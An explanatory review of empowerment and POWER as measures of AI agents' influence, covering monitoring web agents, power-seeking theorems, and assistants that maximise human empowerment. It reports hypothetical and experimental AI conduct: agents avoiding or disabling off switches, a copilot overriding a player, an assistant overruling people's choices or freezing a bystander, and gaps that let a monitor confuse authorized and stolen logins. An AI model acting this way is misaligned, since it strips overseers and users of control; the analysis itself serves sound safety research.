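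The method would be much less useful as an alarm for stopping an agent in time. The score for an action compares it with a later observation, so a monitor can calculate the score only once the action has begun to take effect. The method also depends on variety in the recorded behaviour. In the WebArena tests, this variety came from giving the agent many goals, but an agent that does one job the same way every day provides little. If it logged in to a restricted system every time it reached a certain page, the login would score near zero, as in the password example.

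A low score is also a poor measure of what an agent could do. An agent that reads the page of passwords and then carries on with its work can now log in at any time, but its effective empowerment may not change until it logs in. For small games, Song and colleagues could also calculate potential empowerment, and they found that the agents used a smaller share of it as the games got harder. They had no such maximum for websites, so their web scores cannot show how much influence an agent leaves unused.

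High scores have a different weakness, because authorised actions can also produce them. The instructions that Song and colleagues print tell the agent where to find the passwords, so GPT-4o's logins were authorised. If it had stolen the same passwords, its later observations and scores could have been identical.

Real misconduct is rare, which makes this worse. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) put leading language models in charge of a simulated Linux system and used a language model as a judge to look for power-seeking. After correction for the judge's biases, the estimated rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, 750 agents log in as instructed and 20 gain access that they shouldn't have. An alarm that detects both kinds of access goes off 770 times, and fewer than 3% of those alarms indicate unauthorized access. A judge that reads the agent's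 instructions along with its actions at least has the information needed to distinguish authorized from unauthorized access.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that a highly empowered agent need not seek power. Detecting power-seeking requires looking at what an agent chooses when it has alternatives. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) does this with Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. It analyses how strongly a player's choices favour elements that can be used in many further combinations.

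### Newer models and later work

The models that Song and colleagues tested on WebArena date from 2024 and 2025, and web agents have improved greatly since then. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the best success rate on WebArena rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduced 300 new tasks on 20 web applications, and some of the tasks require the agent to understand audio or video. Agents using GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 62.3% of the new tasks.

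EELMA might work better on such agents, since its worst failure, on the retail tasks, occurred when every model was doing badly. But nobody appears to have published a replication on newer language models. Other papers use empowerment for different purposes. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses it to train assistants to preserve a person's influence. *Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a chain of language-model agents that carries out scientific calculations. It defines the chain's empowerment as the mutual information between the method the chain selects and the result it produces. This mutual information falls if an agent in the chain misreads the selection and runs something else.

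The closest thing to a retest used simulated robots. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) adapted EELMA's pair of scores to continuous movement and trained them on recordings of one robot in a maze and another with a ball. The resulting empowerment maps were reasonable but noisy, and showed only broad trends. Garg and colleagues judged them by eye because they could not calculate the true values.

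Their own method is meant to estimate potential empowerment. It learns 50 skills from the recordings, predicts where each would lead, and adjusts the skills to make their results easier to tell apart. The estimates were highest at the maze's junctions, low in its dead ends, and fell sharply at the entrances to teleporters that sent the robot to a random exit. A version for language models could help measure the potential empowerment of the agent that has read the passwords but not used them.

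An empowerment estimate based on recordings would still depend on what they contain. In one set, the robot did little near the ball except dribble it. When Garg and colleagues kept the learned skills too close to this recorded behaviour, estimated empowerment was low at the ball, where the robot had the most options. If a language-model agent handles every login page the same way, an estimate based on its logs could just as easily leave out its other options.

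## When is an agent's high empowerment itself the danger?

Shutdown lowers an agent's empowerment the way a trap does, because every command has the same result while the power is off. Longer shutdowns lower it more. An agent on the open grid has 5.93 bits of empowerment over five steps. If its operators are going to pause it for the first three steps, it can act only in the last two and has 3.70 bits. If they are going to switch it off permanently, it has zero. An agent motivated by empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid its off switch, just as it avoids cliffs and closets, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive.

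### Keeping away from people

The simulated robot that shuts down whenever a person comes too close has no empowerment within that distance. Salge and Polani calculated its empowerment twice, changing only what the robot expected the person to do over the next three steps. The more accurate forecast produced a sharper boundary between high and low empowerment, so the robot could stay close behind the person and keep its empowerment high. An agent can gain empowerment near its supervisors just by learning to predict them, even though the off switch still works.

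People can lower an agent's empowerment even without an off switch. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, found that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it cannot predict accurately. Their agents avoided collisions for this reason alone. Avoiding collisions is useful in a crowded corridor, but the same motive would keep a robot away from an unpredictable supervisor.

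A computer-controlled game companion had a similar problem. In one simulation that Salge and Polani describe, the player could shoot an arrow that would kill the companion, and the companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely. If the player had five actions and one was a fatal shot, a companion with five moves would have 0.8 × 2.32 = 1.86 bits of empowerment in the line of fire and 2.32 bits out of it. The companion therefore always avoided the line of fire. The researchers then added a "trust" assumption, that the player would never destroy all of the companion's empowerment, which made the companion less inclined to flee.

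Making an agent trust its operators is a doubtful way to keep it from disabling its off switch. The drone described earlier gains 0.23 bits by disabling its shutdown button if it expects a 10% chance that its operators will press it, and nothing if it is certain that they won't. But operators keep a button because they might need it, so an agent with that certainty has a false model of them.

### Is control a limited resource?

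The person's transfer empowerment over the robot measures how much the person's movements can affect the robot's position. It rises just where the robot's own empowerment begins to drop. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared variable is limited, so if one agent has full control of it, the other has none.

Suppose a person and a robot each send an "on" or "off" command to the same lamp. If only the robot's command counts, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp and the person has 0. If a coin toss decides whose command counts, and neither can predict the other's command, each has 0.19 bits. Sharing control this way reduces their combined empowerment from 1 bit to 0.38 bits.

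However, one agent can sometimes gain power without another losing it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group ordering pizza who all like the same toppings but would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them could therefore get any pizza they chose. Tarsney thinks one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's when they want different things and will not defer to each other. Off switches are meant for such conflicts, and they protect people only if the agent defers.

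### POWER, a measure based on goals

Having options benefits an agent even if empowerment is not its motive. Money, tools and continued operation help with almost any goal, which is also why agents trained to maximise empowerment gather materials. Philosophers call these *convergent instrumental goals* because agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue them as means. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a mathematical theory of when this happens. Turner also led the work on attainable utility preservation, which likewise judges a state by how well an agent could pursue various goals from it.

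Their measure, POWER, is how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Each possible goal is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state. V* is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s, when each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

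Suppose an agent can move to any of k end states and stay there, and each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent's POWER is the average value of the largest of these k rewards, which is k/(k + 1), and its empowerment is log₂ k.

| End states within reach | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.91 |
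| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.999 |

Going from 10 end states to 1,000 adds 6.6 bits of empowerment but only 0.09 to POWER, because the best of ten random rewards is usually already high. A large rise in empowerment may therefore be worth very little to an agent with a definite goal.

Turner and colleagues give two other cases where they think empowerment misjudges an agent's control. In one, an agent must go from a hall to one of four rooms, then back to the hall, and so on forever. Its empowerment in the hall is 2 bits over any odd number of steps and 0 over any even number, so empowerment never converges as the horizon grows. POWER does converge, to 0.65 for random rewards between 0 and 1, as γ approaches 1.

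The other case involves choices along the way. Suppose an agent travels to one of two towns and then to one of two ports, where it stays. On one railway each town has a line to a different port, and on another each town has lines to both ports. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment on either railway at every horizon, because empowerment counts only where it ends up. With γ at 0.5 and random rewards as before, its POWER is 0.62 on the first railway and 0.67 on the second, where it can choose the better town and the better port independently. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adapted to such cases by measuring influence over the whole path.

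POWER, too, depends on an arbitrary choice of which goals to average over. If the only goal considered is to be switched off, the off state has the highest POWER.

### Why most goals favour the larger set of futures

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to end state A, and the right door leads to B, C and D. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, and the four rewards come independently from the same distribution, the best end state is behind the right door 75% of the time.

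Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider all the ways of assigning them to the states, so they don't need to assume a distribution. Four different rewards can go to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to A in 6 of these and to an end state behind the right door in the other 18.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes the left door the better choice, swapping the rewards of A and B gives one that makes the right door better. Every reward function that favours the left door therefore has a partner that favours the right, so a majority can never favour the left. This argument requires the futures behind the right door to include a copy of those behind the left, with the states relabelled. In general, it guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour the larger set of futures as the smaller one, without guaranteeing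 any particular margin.

Shutdown fits the pattern because researchers often model it as a single state that an agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues use the example of a Pac-Man video game where moving left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game. That move leads only to the "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

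The theorem about end states applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If each door first opened onto a corridor and the agent cared only about its next state, it would choose each door half the time.

The action with greater POWER is not always the better choice. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route keeps three end states open and a more direct route leads to only two of them. The first route has higher POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the direct route is optimal two thirds of the time, because it can reach the best of the three end states that often.

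### How far does power predict behaviour?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and finds that this biases its choices in three ways: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving its current desires, and towards having more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the idea behind the second bias, arguing that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

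The third bias is the closest to empowerment. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, the first has a one-in-five chance of being its favourite, so the agent waits on the first day 80% of the time.

Gallow argues that these biases don't make catastrophe the default outcome. An action can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. For example, a person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

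A bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival either. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but lets it choose again if it survives. An agent with random desires will probably play, and an agent maximising its one-step empowerment would too. The safe option scores 0 bits because it leaves the agent nothing further to choose. Playing scores 0.83 bits on average because the agent has a five-in-six chance of surviving with two options, which scores 1 bit.

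The bias towards more choices can still be strong. With 1,000 prizes instead of five, the agent waits 99.9% of the time. But if all the later prizes are worth the same to the agent, it is comparing just two values and waits only half the time.

Tarsney gives a limited defense of the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent could bring about from it, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the first position also lets the agent improve on the other position's lotteries whatever the agent's goal, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

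Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense. A dead agent has to accept whatever happens without it, while a living agent can, with some idealisation, get the same result by doing nothing. The same reasoning supports gathering free information, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of every kind of random agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a 25% chance.

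- An agent that is satisfied with nine of the outcomes prefers to rule out the bad one. It then gets a good outcome for certain, compared with a 92% chance in the other position.
- An agent that is satisfied with only one outcome prefers to raise its probability. It gets that outcome 25% of the time, compared with 11% in the other position.

Empowerment is higher in the position that lets an agent rule out an outcome (0.152 bits) than in the one that lets it favour an outcome (0.133 bits). An agent that is hard to please will still choose the position with less empowerment. So a monitor cannot infer from the scores alone which position an agent will try to reach, even if the agent is perfectly rational.

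Power predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of getting almost all of it, because near-absolute power serves nearly any goal. Tarsney expects power to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where pursuing it is risky and means giving up other things. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI system with no serious rivals.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

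Turner and colleagues' proofs cover agents that always act optimally, in worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Applying the results to a trained system requires several further assumptions.

An agent can gain power by learning, even if its surroundings stay the same. An optimal agent can use any plan that exists, including buying the winning lottery ticket, but a real agent can use only the plans it can find. Turner and colleagues therefore also define POWER relative to what an agent knows how to do. In a world with five end states and random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent acting at random has a POWER of 0.50. This rises to 0.75 when the agent has learned to reach three of the end states, and to 0.83 when it can reach all five.

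Later work shows that an agent need not be perfectly skilled to tend to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems to agents whose choices can be redirected by changing a setting, such as the reward function. Even an agent that always chose the worst end state by its own scores would go through the right door in 18 of the 24 assignments. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained agents tend to seek power for most reward functions insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. Whether a given system optimises that reward is an empirical question.

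The second premise is that we can learn about the goals an agent will actually have by counting reward functions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn very little this way. Shuffling the values of an agent that wants to be shut down might produce one that resists shutdown, but nobody trains agents by shuffling values. Thorstad compares this to a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than help her, but this hardly makes a decent person more likely to choose harm.

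This is a serious objection to using the 75% figure as a forecast. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some reward functions are more likely than others. The theorem is still useful because it shows that designers cannot rely on most goals being harmless and have to use training to select against power-seeking.

It is less clear how well training does this. Thorstad is optimistic about language models because they understand a good deal about morality. When asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act as an agent.

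The third premise is that the states in the model correspond to differences that matter to the agent. Thorstad tests this by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If nine Dreamland states replaced A behind the left door, the best of the 12 end states would be behind that door 75% of the time, and the theorem would predict that most agents go to Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same, then counting states was not a good guide to its behaviour. However, an agent that maximised empowerment would enter Dreamland, because empowerment counts the states that the agent can tell apart, regardless of their value.

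Finally, the agent must want power enough to pay for it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people do not try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

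Thorstad accepts that money is useful but notes that most people don't rob banks to get it, because they also care about other things. The theorems mainly support the claim that power is useful, and they support the claim that this leads agents to seek it for optimal agents with arbitrary goals. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents. These gaps weaken the argument for catastrophe more than the argument that agents may resist being switched off, since an agent could resist shutdown just to finish a small task, without any interest in wider control.

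### What a rise or fall can mean

For a monitor, the practical difficulty is that harmless and dangerous events can change empowerment by exactly the same amount. Disabling the shutdown button raises the drone's one-step empowerment from 2.09 bits to 2.32. Securing a loose cable that had been cutting its power one step in ten would have the same effect. A fall has the same ambiguity:

| Change in the drone's empowerment | Possible cause | Effect on the operators' control |
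|---|---|---|
| Rises from 2.09 to 2.32 bits | It secures the loose cable | The shutdown button still works |
| Rises from 2.09 to 2.32 bits | It disables the shutdown button | They can no longer stop it |
| Falls from 2.32 bits to 0 | It lands and shuts down as instructed | They have used their control |
| Falls from 2.32 bits to 0 | It gets stuck in a tree | They can't make it fly either |

Attainable utility preservation penalises every gain in ability, so it would discourage the drone from securing the cable as well as from disabling the button. Rewarding every gain would encourage both. To tell the two actions apart, a monitor also has to measure what people can still make the agent do. In Salge and Polani's simulations, a robot can lose empowerment near a wall or near a person who can stop it, but human-to-robot transfer empowerment rises only near the person.

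## Does an AI that maximises a person's empowerment keep that person in control?

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to avoid being switched off. Several researchers have therefore proposed that an AI should maximise a person's empowerment instead. The formula then uses the person's actions and observations, and the AI becomes part of the surroundings that determine how much the person can do. The proposal is attractive because the AI could help people without knowing what they want.

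### Human empowerment and transfer empowerment

Salge and Polani define human empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to that person's later observations. The robot acts to maximise this capacity. In one of their simulations, a laser beam keeps a person from crossing a room, but the robot can safely block the beam with its body. Salge and Polani calculated the person's empowerment for every position of the robot and found that it was highest where the robot blocked the beam and low where the robot stood right beside the person, in the way. The robot has a clear reason to block the beam only when the person is near enough to walk past the beam.

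When the robot was far away, its exact position made no difference to the person's empowerment, so nothing would stop it from drifting away. Salge and Polani therefore added human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's later observations. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see them. Transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot had a clear line of sight to the person, except within the shutdown distance.

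The game companion described earlier used transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from companion to player. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction because the robot can then raise the score by responding more reliably to the person, rather than needing the person to respond more reliably to it. Rewarding a robot for its influence over a person would also give it a reason to take control away from that person.

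Even in the preferred direction, transfer empowerment measures how consistently the robot responds to the person, not whether it obeys. A robot that always goes left when the person points right scores as high as one that always goes right. Salge and Polani expect people to learn how a robot responds and use their own movements as simple commands. That would work only if the robot's responses stayed the same long enough for people to learn them.

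They also conjecture that a robot maximising human empowerment over a long enough horizon would preserve itself and stay responsive, because a working robot extends what the person can do. This would bring back the off-switch problem. If the robot predicts that the person will have more options while it is running, it has a reason to resist shutdown for the person's sake.

### Helping without knowing the goal

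*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with goal inference, in which a machine guesses a person's goal from their behaviour. In a grid world, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person who wanted to reach a particular cell. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which cell was the goal. The table shows the results of 100 trials with random goals.

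| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Human empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. Maximising empowerment avoided this mistake, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

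Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could change the player's commands but could not see the flags. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so the copilot instead received a bonus for the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one without the bonus.

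This is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it gave them control. The variance measures how widely the craft could move, whoever is steering. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. The difference was not statistically significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over its sideways movement.

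When the empowerment bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can go in more directions than a landed one. The player wanted to land, which meant giving up those options.

Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used effective empowerment to make the approach work in larger worlds. The assistant's reward is an estimate of the person's effective empowerment, calculated from a pair of learned scores like EELMA's. The method eventually did about as well as AvE with two blocks in the grid. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

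They also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, where a program trained to imitate human players took the person's place. The table gives the average game score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

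In Coordination Ring, the assistant followed its partner's lead instead of finishing the dish closest to ready. It waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full. However, Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

Effective empowerment also has a drawback as a goal for an assistant. Like the agent that always walks north, a pilot who has firmly decided to land has no effective empowerment, even with perfect control of the craft. The assistant could get more reward if the pilot became less decisive.

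### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that goes wrong partway through, and the programmer then has to fix it. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

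The training needs only examples of finished code. The procedure picks a random point in a program, then asks a language model how likely the text that follows is. It keeps the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta$$

where π̂ is the probability that the model gives to the whole continuation. The assistant then learns to produce that continuation and no more. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The probability of the whole continuation falls from 0.99 to 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42 as each token is added. With η at 0.32, the continuation must be at least about 80% likely, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

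The link with empowerment comes from an inequality. If A is the next thing the programmer writes and S₊ is the later state of the program, then

$$I(A;S_+ \mid s) \;\le\; H(A \mid s)$$

Predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant may as well write it. The inequality doesn't work in reverse, because a variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. Empower also never calculates how much influence the programmer has after accepting a suggestion, so it only roughly approximates maximising empowerment.

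The researchers trained three small models as assistants on solutions to 4,138 competition problems. A language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the solutions, although the method is meant for text written by people. In tests on 554 new problems, a larger model, either Gemma or Llama-3.3-70B, acted as the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding some code of its own. The alternatives to Empower included untrained assistants and ones trained to write continuations of a fixed length. Gemma solved 17.0–17.8% of the problems with Empower and 7.0–10.1% with the best alternative for each assistant. Llama solved 21.8–28.2% and 17.0–19.8%, respectively.

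The 2025 version of the paper reports an average improvement of 192% over one fixed-length method, but its tables support a smaller figure. Compared with training on 20-token continuations, the average improvement is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. The tables also have no results for a programmer working alone, so readers can't tell from them whether any of the assistants was better than no assistant.

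### What 18 programmers preferred

In the study with real people, 18 participants each worked on one of two short Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Participants used the assistants in random order and didn't know which was which.

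Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) chose Empower as the assistant they would most enjoy using. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%. The reported p-value of 0.015 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports in its 2026 conference abstract that participants also accepted Empower's suggestions 31% more often than the other assistant's. The acceptance rates were 8.08% for Empower and 6.18% for the other assistant, so participants turned down more than nine in ten suggestions from either one.

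Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants may simply have liked an assistant that interrupted less. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower (9.6 against 12.9), but shorter suggestions also leave less to delete.

The study supports the claim that people like an assistant that stops early, but provides little evidence about control over months or years. Nobody measured whether participants understood the finished program, could change it a week later, or became worse at writing code without help. The published results don't include how many participants solved their problem. A beginner who never writes the routine parts might lose a skill, and a 15-minute session would not reveal that loss.

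The researchers suggest extending the method to agents that predict what a person would do next and do it automatically. This would be riskier than the coding study, where participants could reject any suggestion, because a predictable decision can still be important. Suppose a manager approves 99 of every 100 payments. Each decision carries only 0.08 bits of information on average, and approval passes the 80% threshold. The agent would therefore approve every payment itself, including the one in a hundred that the manager's checks are meant to catch.

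### Is human empowerment almost all that alignment needs?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, makes a much larger claim for human empowerment. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, seems to require a detailed account of human values. Cannell argues that a safe AI could mostly do without one, for these reasons:

1. People with very different long-term goals need much the same things first, such as health, knowledge, wealth and influence.
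2. The further ahead a plan looks, the more the best plans for different goals resemble one another. An AI that maximises people's long-term empowerment is therefore already pursuing their long-term goals, whatever they are.
3. A highly capable AI will have to estimate its own empowerment and model other agents anyway. Making it altruistic would mostly be a matter of applying the same estimate to people.

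Cannell adds that values change, so an AI that fixed today's values in place might serve people badly later, whereas options remain useful.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is doubtful. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking of positions by power fits every goal applies to people as well as machines. Two people with different goals can rank the same two positions in opposite orders, and an AI with a single score would have to side with one of them.

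Critics of Cannell's argument mostly object that people want things besides power, such as having fun and avoiding suffering, as ends in themselves. Evolution may have given people these desires because the desires led to power, but people don't have fun in order to gain power. An AI that cared only about empowerment would preserve fun and freedom from suffering only as long as they were useful for empowerment.

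Another objection is that people acquire power to use it. They also discount the future, giving more weight to a good dinner tonight than to slightly more money in thirty years. An AI that maximised its user's power would always prefer saving. Cannell largely accepts this and proposes using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which is why the claim is only that empowerment is *almost* enough. Someone then has to decide when the long term begins. If it begins too soon, the AI saves what the user would rather use, and if it begins too late, the AI needs the detailed account of human values that empowerment was supposed to replace.

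People also choose to restrict themselves, as when a tourist boards a submarine or a protester asks friends to tie them to a tree. One critic compared these cases to the copilot that refused to land. Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test, because a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would have more options after landing safely. This answers the lander case well, but it doesn't cover people who knowingly accept a permanent loss. The hardest case is assisted dying, which is legal in several countries. Cannell thinks a fully aligned AI would prevent suicide and relieve the suffering behind it, while a critic held that choosing to die can sometimes be right.

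Finally, people care about one another, and many would not want unlimited power for themselves. Cannell agrees that maximising one person's empowerment could end in tragedy and suggests empowering humanity more broadly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that even ordinary assistance to a user can reduce a bystander's empowerment.

### The child and the stair fence

Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who enables a child to make choices, but parents also put fences across stairs. Suppose a toddler can reach 10 places on a landing and another 6 on the stairs. Opening the fence raises the toddler's empowerment over the next few minutes from 3.32 bits to 4, so an AI that maximises empowerment over that horizon would open it.

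Now suppose the AI looks years ahead, when a healthy child will have 10 bits of empowerment and a badly injured one will have 2. If opening the fence brings a 5% chance of such an injury, the child's average empowerment falls from 10 bits to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6 bits, so the AI keeps the fence shut. The longer horizon gives the right answer here. Salge and Polani make a similar point about environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to prevent lasting damage. They consider their method best suited to immediate consequences.

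But the same calculation would also favour keeping an adult off a mountain. If a climb carries a 5% chance of the same injury, staying at home gives 0.4 bits more empowerment. Unlike the toddler, the climber can weigh the risk, but empowerment doesn't include anybody's right to decide. Having children raises the same difficulty. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a baby has far fewer options for holidays, and that nobody wants an assistant to obstruct the decision to have children.

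An AI that maximises a person's empowerment will therefore overrule that person whenever it predicts that their choice will reduce their options. One reply to Cannell proposes that the AI should instead point out ways to gain power and wait for permission. The person would then make the final decision, though the AI could still influence them through its advice.

### Whose model of the world?

The fence calculation relied on an adult's knowledge of stairs. A toddler who doesn't know about falling would think an open fence only adds options. An AI that used the toddler's beliefs would open the fence, so it seems the AI should use the most accurate model available.

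An accurate model causes a different problem, because the AI can count influence that the person doesn't know how to use. Suppose a panel has eight buttons that produce eight different results, but the user doesn't know which button does what. An AI that knows the wiring calculates that the user has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, yet the user has only a one-in-eight chance of getting the result they want. A critic of Cannell describes an extreme version, in which a machine encrypts everything a person does and uses the output to decide the fate of the universe, giving the person enormous influence but no way to direct it.

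If empowerment is calculated from the user's own beliefs, the scrambled panel gives the user 0 bits, which better describes their position. But the same method gives 3 bits if the buttons are disconnected and the user wrongly believes they work. An AI trained to raise that number could do so by convincing people that they were in control.

The AI also needs a model of the person's body and senses. Salge and Polani note that which human senses the model includes determines which abilities the robot will protect. In their simulations the person sensed only position, so the robot had a reason to protect only the person's freedom of movement.

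The AI could combine the two models, using the person's beliefs to predict which button they would press for each goal and an accurate model to predict what the button would do. It would then count how often the person got what they wanted, which would detect both the scrambled panel and the disconnected one. However, mutual information would not work as the measure, because it stays the same when the results are shuffled among the buttons. The AI would need a list of goals that people might have, which human empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

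## What happens when several people share the world with the AI?

An AI that maximises one person's empowerment treats everyone else as part of the environment. If it can give its user more room to act by blocking a colleague's way, its objective does not penalise doing so. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures how often this happens in a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid.

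### A user, a bystander and an assistant

Each world is a grid of five cells by five, with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal cell, earn a point and get a new goal somewhere else. The assistant learns to help the user, and what happens to the bystander has no effect on its reward. The researchers define the bystander's disempowerment as

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

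where J_B is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. π_A is the trained assistant's behaviour, and π_ref is that of an assistant that acts at random. A positive D_B means that the bystander has less influence than they would have had beside the random assistant.

The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant once to maximise the user's empowerment and once by goal inference. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

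| What the assistant can do | Maximising user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. The researchers suggest that an assistant using goal inference treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop it. The assistant using empowerment has less reason to intervene because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

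These rates are weaker evidence of harm than they look, because the definition counts even a tiny drop. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would produce a drop in about half of the layouts by chance. Only the 96% rate is far above that level. The 31% and 27% rates are well below it, which suggests that those assistants helped the bystander more often than they did harm.

Whether a bystander counts as disempowered also depends on the baseline, which here is an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box where it was. The bystander counts as disempowered because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, but an assistant that did nothing would have left them just as stuck. A random assistant that could freeze people would sometimes do so, which lowers the baseline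 and may explain part of the fall to 27%.

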